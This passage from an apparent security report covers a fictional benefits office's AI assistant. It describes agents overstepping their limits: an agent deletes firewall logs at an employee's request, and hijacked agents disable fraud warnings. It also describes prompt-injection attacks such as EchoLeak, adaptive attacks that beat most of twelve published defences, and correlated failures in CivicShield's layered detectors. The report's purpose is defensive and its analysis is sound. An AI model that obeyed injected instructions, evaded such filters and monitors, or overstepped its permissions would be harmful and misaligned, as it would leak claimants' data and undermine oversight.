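The five numbers should not be added up, because the assistant's harmless write access would offset its ability to leak files, and an attacker needs only the files. The most worrying combination is a 3 for both reversibility and detection, because the harm would be permanent and could continue for months. A sensible rule would be to lower at least one of those two scores, or limit the data within reach, before the assistant goes into service.

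The sheet's scores also reflect changes that FIPS 199 ratings don't. If the office limited the assistant to the file of the person who wrote in, the first answer would fall from 3 to 2. If it upgraded the assistant to an agent that could complete cases, the second answer would rise from 1 to 3. NCSC-IE describes a scenario with similar agents, in which a criminal takes over agents that process tax returns, switches off fraud warnings and triggers large numbers of false refunds.

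The office should fill in the sheet again after each major model update or change of permissions. It should also test its answer about detection, for instance by planting a harmless fake case file and timing how long staff take to notice that the assistant has opened it.

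## CivicShield and the tests of filters against attack

The benefits office's scoring sheet leaves out how likely an attack is to succeed. An office can get some evidence on this by having testers attack its system before outsiders do. Most published tests concern filters and similar defences, which are meant to stop hostile text from controlling a model. CivicShield, the proposal for government chatbots that came up in the MyCity case, combines several of these defences in layers.

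### How testers build attacks on public services

Lee, Kim and Whang (2025), in *SAIF*, propose a four-stage method for writing test prompts for public-sector AI. If the benefits office ran a public chatbot, its testers might use the method like this:

1. They choose a risk, such as identity theft.
2. They design a scenario in which the risk could arise. For example, someone asks the chatbot for another claimant's details. Scenarios can also involve images or video.
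3. They apply a jailbreak method, which disguises the request or discourages the model from refusing it. The request might become a joke or a hypothetical case.
4. They vary the prompt type, for instance by asking the model to reason in steps or to play a role.

People then rate each answer for how far it shows the harm in question.

SAIF's main advantage is coverage. The three researchers list 37 example risks, three jailbreak methods and six prompt types, which give 666 combinations even with only one scenario per risk. But they report no measured results, so it is unknown whether it finds more flaws than a simpler approach.

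SAIF also leaves out attacks like EchoLeak, in which the attacker hid instructions in an email, because its stages only disguise requests that a user types. Its output is a fixed list of prompts, which is a weaker test than an adaptive attack.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, revising each prompt based on how close the last one came to working. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

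| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors that look for hostile text | Above 90% for each |
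| PIGuard | Another detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought all three defenses were excellent.

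The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, meaning that at least one participant broke each case.

These rates describe attackers who could try repeatedly, so they do not mean that nine in ten hostile emails would work. The attackers also had a lot of computing power, and when attacking the detectors they could see how confident the detector was in each verdict. A stranger who emails the benefits office cannot see that score and may get no reply. But a serious attacker could buy the same product and practise on it in private, so security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the defence.

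Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and they stop some simple attacks.

### Later tests and stronger defences

A 2026 test supports the main finding but gives lower numbers. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven defences on two small open models, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most successful attack. On one model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

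Part of the rise may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. Running the adaptive attacks on all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers used only 40 that they had picked as vulnerable. The rates are lower than those Nasr and colleagues found, but this does not show that defences have improved, because the two teams used different models and attacks and tested several of the same defences.

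He and colleagues also built a defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against the other. If each attack ran on 40 cases, that is 7 and 9 successes out of 240. These results are very good, but they come from RETA's developers, who used automated attacks. Most of the 12 broken defences had also looked good in their developers' own tests. The benefits office could not install RETA on its own either, because only the supplier can retrain a commercial model.

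DataFilter is easier to adopt because it works with any model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model to read the user's request alongside the outside text and delete any instructions planted in that text. On three benchmarks, the filter cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from over 40% to about 2%, and the protected model lost about 1% of its usefulness.

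The researchers then tried two kinds of adaptive attack. Prompts they wrote themselves to fool DataFilter succeeded at most 1% of the time. A much stronger automated attack succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% when the model had no defence. The results for the automated attack came from one of the researchers behind the attacks on the 12 defences. A supplier could truthfully call either attack an "adaptive test", so a buyer needs to know how strong the attack was.

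A filter can also get a low attack success rate by deleting useful text. An early version of DataFilter did not receive the user's request, and it got a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo by deleting everything that looked like an instruction. In the benefits office, it might have deleted a claimant's request for a form. DataSentinel, a detector in the same tests, cut the share of tasks an agent completed from 81.4% to 36.6% when there was no attack.

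Filters can check a model's output as well as its input. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as a database access code, in a system prompt and had an AI attacker try to extract them, ten attempts at a time. Screening the input failed first, after about 390 attempts. Of the other single defences that relied on the model, the most durable lasted about 2,770 attempts. A simple program that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt never failed. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells a tool for checking such defences.

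The researchers conclude that ordinary software should enforce security limits, since users cannot persuade it to ignore a rule. The advice is sensible, but their test could hardly have shown the output filter failing. The filter and the scoring program both looked only for exact pieces of the system prompt, so both would have missed a secret that the model revealed in a disguised form. The total number of attacks is also unclear, because the paper gives 15,000 but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.

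An exact filter works better for an access code than for a claimant's address, because the benefits office has 40,000 addresses and the recipient's own address often belongs in the letter. A program could still compare any address in a draft with the one in the recipient's file and hold the letter if they differ.

All the models in these tests came out before mid-2026. Newer models may resist more attacks, but a supplier would have to show that with an equally strong test.

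### CivicShield's seven layers

Deep and colleagues also found some evidence that stacking defences helps. When they combined all their defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none leaked a secret. Each defence that relied on the model had leaked secrets well before 5,000 attacks when used alone.

CivicShield takes stacking further. Patil, its only author, borrowed ideas from network security, aviation and immunology so that the layers would have different weaknesses.

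| Layer | What it does | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Zero-trust foundation | Limits what each session may do and verifies who wrote the system prompt | No |
| 2. Perimeter defence | Converts disguised characters to plain text and looks for known attack patterns | Yes |
| 3. Semantic firewall | Compares the meaning of a message with hostile and legitimate examples | Yes |
| 4. Conversation tracking | Keeps a risk score that rises or falls with each message | Yes |
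| 5. Anomaly detection | Looks for conversations that differ statistically from normal ones | Yes |
| 6. Several models | Compares answers from different models when a question is risky | No |
| 7. Human escalation | Passes difficult or suspicious conversations to staff | No |

The fourth layer is meant to catch attackers who start with harmless questions and gradually move towards a forbidden one. A filter that checks each message separately may not flag any of them.

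Patil simulated four of the layers on 716 hostile and 720 harmless scenarios. The layers detected 522 of the hostile scenarios (72.9%) and raised false alarms on 99 of the harmless ones (13.8%). But most of these detections only flagged the message, which means the chatbot still processes it while the system records it for review and consults other models. The system blocked a message only when there was further evidence, such as a second suspicious message in the same conversation. It blocked 210 hostile scenarios (29.3%) and 21 harmless ones (2.9%).

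The paper's summary puts the 72.9% detection rate next to the 2.9% false alarm rate, as if one setting achieved both. At a 2.9% false alarm rate, the system blocks fewer than a third of attacks. Patil argues that the flag rate matters more because flagged messages go on to the deeper layers, but the simulation did not include those layers.

The choice of attacks also limits how far the simulation's results apply to a benefits office. Of the 716 hostile scenarios, 516 came from two public collections of harmful requests, which mainly test whether a chatbot will produce dangerous or abusive content. None hid instructions in a document. Patil wrote the other 200 himself and found them easier to catch. The system detected 70% of those he had modelled on one public collection, but only 47% of the requests in that collection. It caught all 70 gradual attacks, but he had written those too, and no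 attacker adapted to the system.

In a follow-up, he gave 30 of the missed prompts to TinyLlama, a very small language model, and it complied with 26. He estimated that 23.5% of all the attacks would succeed. This may be too low, because it counts every flagged message as stopped, although the chatbot would still process it. But a government would normally use a much stronger model, which would probably refuse more of these requests.

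### Why four layers missed more than a quarter of attacks

Suppose four layers each catch 70% of attacks and fail independently of one another. An attack has a 30% chance of getting past each layer, so its chance of getting past all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

CivicShield's four simulated layers missed 194 of 716 attacks, or 27.1%, which is more than 30 times as many.

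One reason is that most of the layers were much weaker than 70%. Adding up the published results for each type of attack gives these overall detection rates:

| Layer | Attacks detected | Share of 716 |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Perimeter defence | 44 | 6% |
| 3. Semantic firewall | 495 | 69% |
| 4. Conversation tracking | 86 | 12% |
| 5. Anomaly detection | 182 | 25% |
| All four together | 522 | 73% |

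Conversation tracking scored badly mainly because most of the attacks were single messages, with no earlier conversation to track. The semantic firewall caught nearly all the detected attacks, and the other three layers together caught only 27 that it had missed.

The weak layers explain only part of the result. If these four layers had failed independently, they would have missed

0.94 × 0.31 × 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.19,

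or 19% of attacks. The remaining 8 percentage points come from correlated failure, in which an attack that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the next. Two proofreaders who use the same faulty dictionary will miss the same misspelling, and adding a third with that dictionary won't help.

In CivicShield's simulation, layers 3, 4 and 5 all relied on one small language model that turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The semantic firewall compared those numbers with those of 15 hostile example sentences, mostly about hacking and stealing data. It therefore caught all ten requests about malware in one collection but only two of the ten about harassment or discrimination, which used quite different words. When the firewall rated a message as low risk, the conversation tracker raised its own risk score by only half as much as usual. Five of the anomaly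 detector's six measurements also depended on the same lists of numbers.

Patil recognises this problem and tries to estimate its effect. For a gradual attack facing layers 3, 4, 5 and 7, he puts the chance of success at 0.045% if the layers fail independently and 8.2% if their failures are strongly correlated. His formula seems to give about 4.3% for the second case, but this discrepancy hardly matters because the success rates he puts into the formula are estimates, not measurements.

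Layers that check different things would fail together less often. For example, a rule that compares the address in a letter with the one in the case file doesn't depend on how an attacker words an email, so it is likely to add more protection than another program that judges whether the email sounds hostile.

### False alarms in 100,000 conversations

Suppose a national benefits chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, 100 of them hostile, and CivicShield performs as it did in the simulation.

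| Setting | Hostile conversations caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 harmless conversations | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 73 | 13,786 | About 1 in 190 |
| Block | 29 | 2,897 | About 1 in 100 |

Most flags are false alarms because harmless conversations outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1. If there were ten times as many attacks, about 5% of the flags would be genuine. With the original 100 attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 13.8% to about 0.07% for half of the flags to be genuine.

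Spending one minute on each flagged conversation would take about 231 hours a day, or full-time work for 29 people. Staff would probably start dismissing flags without reading them, and might then dismiss the 73 genuine ones. Patil plans for 5–10% of questions to go to several models for comparison, but the flags alone would exceed that.

False blocks harm people more directly than false flags. The system blocked 21 of the 150 longer, harmless conversations about government services, or 14%. It blocked none of the single-message prompts, which made up most of the harmless scenarios and brought the average down to 2.9%. At 14%, the national chatbot would wrongly block nearly 14,000 conversations a day.

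The real rate could well be lower, because Patil put security-related wording into 40% of the longer conversations to make them difficult. The figure is also hard to reconcile with his own rules. The anomaly detector raised most of the alarms in these conversations, but under those rules an alarm from that detector alone should not block anyone. An agency would have to measure the rate on its own users' conversations before it switched on blocking.

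Patil warns that anomaly detection may wrongly flag people with cognitive disabilities and people writing in a second language more often than others, because they phrase things in less common ways. He proposes always giving blocked users another route, such as a transfer to a member of staff. This would reduce the harm, but the agency would need enough staff to handle the transfers.

### What a filter can be relied on to do

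A filter can cheaply stop many attacks that people copy from the internet or try without much effort. DataFilter cuts the success rate of fixed attacks from over 40% to about 2%, while adding less than 0.05 cents and 0.6 seconds to a task. This alone may justify using a filter on a public chatbot that gets a lot of casual mischief.

A filter is much less reliable against someone who keeps trying. If it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from the failures, so the chance should be higher.

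An attacker who needs 390 attempts to get past a filter leaves 389 failures in the logs, so an office that counts failures for each user can block the attacker early. This works better for a chatbot than for a shared mailbox, because someone attacking by email can practise elsewhere and send the office only the email that works.

In the benefits office, a filter could show a warning beside the draft when a claimant's email looked suspicious. The caseworker already has to read the draft, so a false alarm would take her a few seconds and would not cut off the claimant. If the office received 1,000 emails a day and the filter wrongly flagged 13.8% of them, each of the 60 caseworkers would see two or three false warnings a day. That is tolerable, though the caseworkers may pay less attention to the warnings after a few months.

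The office should not let the assistant open more files or take more actions just because it has a filter, since some hostile text will get through. Before buying a filter, the office should ask the supplier how many attacks the testers tried, whether they knew how the filter worked, and whether people as well as software took part. It should also run the filter on a few thousand of its own past emails, because the supplier's false alarm rate is weak evidence of how often the filter will wrongly flag claimants' emails.

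## Measures that limit what a compromised or rogue system can do

Some hostile emails will get past any filter, and a filter doesn't stop the model from making mistakes of its own or an agent from exceeding its task. The fictional benefits office therefore needs to limit in advance how much harm its assistant could do. It has little control over which instructions the model follows, but much more over which files the assistant can open, what it can change and whom it can contact.

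*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers agents that write software, likewise argues that the limits ordinary software enforces on an agent determine how far an injected instruction can spread if it goes undetected. It also argues that a defence fails if it relies only on the model's training and prompt wording.

### One case file at a time

The office's biggest weakness is the service account that can open all 40,000 case files. In the redesigned system, a caseworker who opens an email selects the claimant's file, and the case system gives the assistant a temporary key to that file and that email. The key expires when the software saves the draft. The model doesn't choose the file, so nothing in an email can make it open a different one.

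This change limits attacks, mistakes and rogue behaviour. In the earlier example of a letter that gave a man his former wife's new address, the key would not have opened her file, whatever made the assistant look for it. The address could still leak if the caseworker selected the wrong file or if the man's own file mentioned it.

Temporary keys take more work to set up than one shared account, and an old case system may not support them. Caseworkers also lose time on claims that involve two files, such as when a couple has just separated. They will want a quick way to add a second file, but if it is too quick, they may add one out of habit.

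The office should also limit who can edit the guidance manual. Any caseworker can currently add a page, so an attacker needs only one stolen password to poison it. Requiring a second person to approve each change would prevent this but delay urgent corrections.

Each AI tool also needs its own account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the joint guidance CISA and its foreign partners issued in May 2026, gives an example. An organisation lets a purchasing agent use its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, gains all of the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs delay detection because they show a trusted agent doing things it has permission to do.

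The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with keys that expire when the job ends, and checking its permissions at every request instead of once at start-up. If the benefits office later bought a second tool to read scanned documents, it could use the tools' separate accounts to see which one had opened a file, and could switch one off without stopping the other. However, someone has to keep a register of accounts, and a key that expires too early will interrupt the work.

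### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

EchoLeak depended on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data out. The benefits office usually needs both a claimant's email and her file to answer her, so it cannot easily keep the stranger's text away from the private data, but it can block most of the ways to send data out.

The window that shows drafts should display plain text and load nothing from the internet. The servers that run the assistant should be able to contact only the case system, the mailbox and the model's supplier. Caseworkers could no longer search the web through the assistant, and drafts would have live links to forms only if the office's own software added them from an approved list. That list has to be short, because EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses.

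Restricting only the servers would leave other ways to steal data. *MATRA* (2026) analyses how a malicious customer could steal other customers' data through an AI agent called OpenClaw. Running the agent in an isolated container reduced the risk to low for commands that contact the internet directly. The risk stayed high for messages and for content that loads when someone views an answer, because both work outside the container. It was moderate for links, because someone has to click them. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but EchoLeak supports them, because the employee's browser sent the request that carried the stolen data.

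Data can also leak through the letter itself. A hidden instruction could make the assistant copy something from the file into the reply, and files often mention other people. The office should check drafts for other people's addresses and take the recipient's address from the case system, never from the email.

A stricter design uses two processes. One reads the claimant's email without access to any file and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the subject and the month. The other drafts the reply from the form and the case file, and never receives the email itself. An instruction hidden in the email can do little through a field that accepts only a month or a subject from a list. But claimants often write about circumstances that no form would cover, and the assistant would miss them.

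### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies a similar separation to agents. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a paper on automated injection attacks, explains that such an agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the text cannot add an action or change the order.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also proposes limiting an agent to its user's permissions. In its example, an agent is sorting a user's morning email when one email tells it to forward the finance team's messages to an outside address and then delete the email itself. The architecture checks whether the user has permission to forward finance messages to outsiders, rather than trying to recognise the instruction as a filter would. If she does not have permission, the agent cannot forward them either,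 however persuasive the email is.

Suppose the benefits office upgraded its assistant to an agent that could send routine replies. With a design like CaMeL, it might answer a question about a reduced payment as follows:

1. The caseworker selects the claimant's file and the task "explain a payment". A planning model sees this request but not the email.
2. The planning model writes a plan: get the last two payment records, find the relevant page of the manual, draft a reply and send it to the claimant's registered address.
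3. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email, the records and the manual page and writes the reply.
4. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks each action against the office's rules on where data may go.

When an agent must follow a fixed plan, an instruction in an email to open another file or send the reply elsewhere has no effect, because neither action is in the plan. The plan also limits rogue behaviour, since the agent cannot search other people's files when a document is missing.

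The design protects the system's actions better than the text it writes. A hidden instruction can still make the second model write a false or insulting reply, and a false page in the manual will still lead to wrong advice. A careless plan can also let an attacker influence the system's actions, for example by sending the reply to whatever address the email gives.

The main drawback of planning before reading is that the agent loses flexibility, which *Learning to Inject* describes as what makes agents useful in practice. For example, one email may ask why a payment fell, report a new baby and request a form. An agent that plans before reading the email cannot tailor its plan to those three tasks. The office could instead let a model read the email and choose from a list of approved plans. A malicious email could then influence which plan the model chooses, but could not add a new one.

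The time the office loses depends on how many emails fit a plan. Suppose 700 of 1,000 daily emails fit one, and the agent saves ten minutes on each email it handles. Caseworkers would have to handle the other 300 without the agent, which would take 50 hours a day longer than with it, or 50 minutes for each of the 60 caseworkers.

The attacks in *Learning to Inject* work by influencing which tools an agent uses, so their success against ordinary agents is not evidence about CaMeL. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims include task performance as well as attack results. Buyers should ask for both, preferably from tests on work like their own.

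### When human approval fails

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a person first approve any agent action in which an error could have serious consequences, such as deleting important records. They add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

*Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting in its experiments, and suggests that training models to do this may be an effective defence. The habit is useful, but the office should not depend on it, because a model that an attacker has misled may also misjudge when to ask.

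Human approval can fail when people have too many cases to review. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 cases a day and 60 caseworkers split the work of approving them. Each caseworker gets about 17 cases a day, which take nearly an hour and a half to check properly at five minutes each. If one case in 200 is wrong, she sees an error about once every 12 working days, and by then she may be clicking "approve" out of habit.

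The office could require approval only for new bank accounts and large changes in payment. If these made up 5% of cases, staff would check 50 requests a day, which would take about four hours of staff time in total. Smaller errors would go through unchecked, and an attacker could keep each change below the approval threshold, so the office would also need a daily cap on the total amount the agent can change.

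Managers can measure attention by mixing in a few cases with known errors and counting how many the caseworkers catch. What the approval screen shows also affects whether they catch errors. If an agent used a payslip from a former partner's file to set a payment, a caseworker who saw only the payslip and the new amount would probably approve it. She would be more likely to notice the error if the screen also showed which file the payslip came from.

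Approval also has to come before the harm. In EchoLeak, the data left as soon as the browser displayed the answer, so a person reviewing the answer would have been too late. The joint guidance says that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and suggests having several agents approve moderately risky actions. This would allow more actions to be reviewed, but agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, as CivicShield's layers did.

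### Logs, updates and the off switch

An agent should not be able to alter the record of what it did. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent installs security updates, and a malicious employee asks it to also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In the benefits office, the case system should record each file the assistant opens and keep the record on a separate machine that the assistant cannot write to.

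The temporary keys make these logs much more useful because, when the assistant has a key to only one file, any attempt to open another is a failed request that can set off an alert. When the assistant could open any file, a strange search looked like normal work.

The office could limit the personal data in its logs by deleting the full text of prompts after 90 days, since the letters stay in the case files, and keeping the list of opened files for a year. Someone also has to respond to the alerts. NCSC-IE found that few Irish public bodies had monitoring specific to AI, although only 12 people answered its survey.

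To guard against a faulty update, the office should ask the supplier to keep the current version of the model in place until the office has tested the next one. NCSC-IE's guidelines, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), recommend retesting after model updates, major patches and changes to the system prompt. The office should test changes to the model's instructions and surrounding software as well as new models, because such changes caused Grok's public failures in 2025.

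Suppose the office tests a new version by rerunning 300 past questions with known answers. If the version gets 1% of such questions wrong, the test has a 95% chance of revealing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it gets 0.1% wrong, the chance is only 26%. Staying on an old version is also risky, because the office may miss security fixes.

If a test or an alert reveals a serious fault, someone needs the authority to stop the assistant immediately. A kill switch should cancel the assistant's keys to the case system, since closing a chat window might leave an agent running. In one of NCSC-IE's worked examples, a department sets up and tests separate kill switches for the public and staff versions of a chatbot. Xavier proposes deciding in advance which events trigger a suspension, though he has not tested the idea. If the trigger is too sensitive, an attacker could shut down the service by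 sending suspicious emails.

The switch is useful only if the office can manage without the assistant. If the assistant saves ten minutes on each of 1,000 emails a day, switching it off adds 167 hours of daily work, or nearly three hours per caseworker. The office could first answer people who face eviction or have missed a payment, and let other replies wait. It should practise working this way for a day every few months. An office that has cut staff because of the assistant may have too few people left to switch it off.

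### The scoring sheet after the redesign

With these changes to the drafting assistant, the office can answer the five severity questions again.

| Question | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data can it reach? | 3 | **2** | It can open one claimant's file and one email at a time |
| What can it do? | 1 | **1** | It still only writes drafts |
| How many people could one fault affect? | 3 | **2** | Weekly checks of letters should catch a false manual page after a few hundred replies |
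| Can the office reverse the harm? | 3 | **3** | It cannot make a leaked address secret again |
| How long before someone notices? | 3 | **2** | Alerts and weekly checks should reveal most faults within days or weeks |

The assistant now meets the condition for going into service, because the office has both limited the data it can reach and shortened the detection time. But two of the improvements depend on staff doing the checks. At 1,000 emails a day, a false manual page that affected one reply in 20 would spoil 250 letters in a five-day week. With a monthly check, it could spoil more than 1,000. The detection score is also provisional until staff notice a planted fake case file in time.

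The office can further reduce the worst harm by blocking the assistant's access to the files of people at risk of violence and having caseworkers write the letters in those cases. This would not change the score on the sheet, because leaking someone's illness is also irreversible. An agent that completed cases would still score 3 for what it can do, even with every measure in place.

### Official guidance and its legal force

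Most official advice on these measures is voluntary. NCSC-IE describes its guidelines as "advisory rather than mandatory". The Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption* (2026) dates them to 30 June. The New Zealand Government's *Security and GenAI* advises public agencies to treat generative AI like other software. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) warns US state and local governments that attackers are already testing prompt injections.

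| Guidance | Covers | Main advice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | AI agents | Use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with minimal access | Advisory |
| NCSC-IE | All AI in Irish public bodies | Build in security from design to retirement | Advisory, alongside binding EU law |
| New Zealand Government | Generative AI in public agencies | Certify and accredit systems before release | Guidance that refers to the government's security manual |
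| Center for Internet Security | Generative AI in US state and local government | Adopt an acceptable use policy and further safeguards | Advisory |

Irish bodies' binding duties come mainly from EU law. They must follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EU is also phasing in its AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist tampering. When NCSC-IE wrote its risk assessment, Ireland had not yet passed the law to implement NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive.

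In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays for AI, which would adapt its catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies to uses such as assistants and agents. Because the catalogue is mandatory, the overlays could affect agencies more directly than general advice does.

The documents differ most on sensitive data. The joint guidance would rule out an agent that completes benefit cases, because that work is sensitive and not low-risk. The New Zealand Government says that basic security measures can help bring the risk of generative AI to an acceptable level, and it treats access to information as one factor to assess. New Zealand's cyber agency also helped write the joint guidance. The two positions are compatible if the joint guidance applies only to agents, but then which position applies to a system depends on whether an office calls it an agent.

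To support its approach, New Zealand's page describes an unnamed agency whose public chatbot could retrieve and share privileged information. Testers found the misconfiguration before launch, and sensitivity labels helped the agency fix it quickly. The case is a good argument for testing, but Copilot's failure to obey such labels shows that an office should not rely on labels alone.

Ireland's NCSC-IE gives the example of a chatbot that answers the public's general questions about entitlements and helps caseworkers find policy. The chatbot has no access to live case files and does not decide who is eligible. If the benefits office copied this design, its assistant would have no case files to leak, but it also could not explain why a particular claimant's payment fell.

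Australian advice on AI varies with the use. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to use AI for cyber defence, starting with lower-risk tasks and giving agents more autonomy and access later. In a notice on 11 August, after an incident with an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. There is a similar tension in the joint guidance, which recommends increasing agents' access in stages but also limiting them to low-risk work.

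The joint guidance is the most useful of these documents for containing an agent, but it does not measure how much each practice reduces harm, and the agencies acknowledge that methods for testing agents are immature. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. In the benefits office, for example, ordinary software could answer many payment questions by filling in a standard letter, with no model to attack.

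### What to put in the supplier's contract

The benefits office depends on its supplier for several of these measures. NCSC-IE recommends contract terms on notice of incidents, the use of data for training and what happens when the contract ends. The table adds terms on logs and model changes, and its time limits are only examples.

| Term | What the contract could require | Problem it addresses |
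|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | A message to a named contact within 24 hours, with details to follow | The office may keep using a compromised system |
| Logs | Copies of prompts, answers and records of access by the supplier's staff | The office cannot investigate from the supplier's summary alone |
| Changes | 30 days' notice of new models, instructions and features, except urgent security repairs | An untested change could affect thousands of letters |
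| Data use | No training on the office's data, and notice of new subcontractors | Case data may spread beyond the office's control |
| Exit | Return of data in a usable format, then written confirmation of deletion | The office may be unable to leave, or may leave files behind |

Suppliers have a good reason to resist telling customers about a flaw before it is fixed, since a warning to thousands of customers could also reach attackers. The contract could let the supplier withhold technical details but require it to offer a temporary precaution, such as a way to exclude outside email from the assistant's searches. As far as Ravia knew, Copilot customers had no such option during EchoLeak.

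The office also needs to check that the supplier keeps its promises. In another worked example from NCSC-IE, a department confirms every month that an update has not re-enabled training on the department's data. The agency also recommends agreeing on a joint incident plan, with named contacts on both sides. Services Australia's experience with a warning that sat unread in a general inbox supports this, although OpenAI was not its supplier.

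A small office may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. It can gain some bargaining power by buying jointly with other public bodies, or it can run an open model itself, as the department in the Irish chatbot example does. An office that runs its own model controls the versions, logs and off switch, but it also has to find and repair security flaws. The Irish department handles several hundred thousand enquiries a year and has a dedicated engineering team. An office with 60 caseworkers would probably be safer with a competent supplier and an assistant that can open only one file.

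## The cases compared by harm, detection and recovery

The benefits office scored its assistant before anything had gone wrong. After an incident, officials use different grading systems, based on what happened. A national cyber incident scale ranks an incident by its effect on the country or the victim, which helps a government decide how to respond. The EU's AI Act classifies an incident as either "serious" or not, and the company or public body behind the system may have to report a serious one.

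### The American and British cyber scales

A US civilian agency has one hour to notify CISA after its central security or technology staff identify an incident, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. CISA then assigns the incident to one of seven levels.

| Level | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Imminent threat to critical services on a wide scale, the stability of the national government or American lives |
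| Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
| Medium | May have such an impact |
| Low | Unlikely to have one |
| Baseline – minor | Highly unlikely to have one |
| Baseline – negligible | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

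Most of the levels combine how likely harm is with how bad it would be. To choose a level, CISA scores eight attributes, including the effect on services, the type of information lost and how hard it would be to recover. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, CISA multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to get a total between 0 and 100.

A weighted average can hide one very bad result. If all eight weights were equal, an incident with the maximum score for information loss and zero for everything else would get only 12.5. Outsiders cannot work out an official score because the public calculator, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses "notional" values that differ from CISA's own settings.

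The affected agency decides whether an incident is "major" and must tell Congress within seven days if it is. CISA suggests calling an incident "major" if it meets the criteria for High.

Britain sorts cyber incidents into six categories, from a national emergency (1) to a localised incident (6). The category depends heavily on who the victim is. NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* puts an attack with a serious impact on central government in category 2, and one with a serious impact on a medium-sized organisation in category 4. Every category requires a cyber attack or early signs of one. The American definition of an incident is wider and includes breaches of an organisation's rules on acceptable use.

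### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

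Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to national regulators. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, they normally have 15 days from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. Providers may send an incomplete report first.

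The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these rules by August 2025. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), that September, and no final version appears to be public. The draft interprets "indirectly" broadly. Under the draft, a credit-scoring system indirectly causes harm if it wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a bank then refuses them a loan. But the draft interprets the rights category narrowly and would require a report only for significant interference on a large scale. One family's wrongful loss of housing support might therefore not require a report, however badly the family suffered.

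In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, also shows the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 73, the reporting duty, formally applies |
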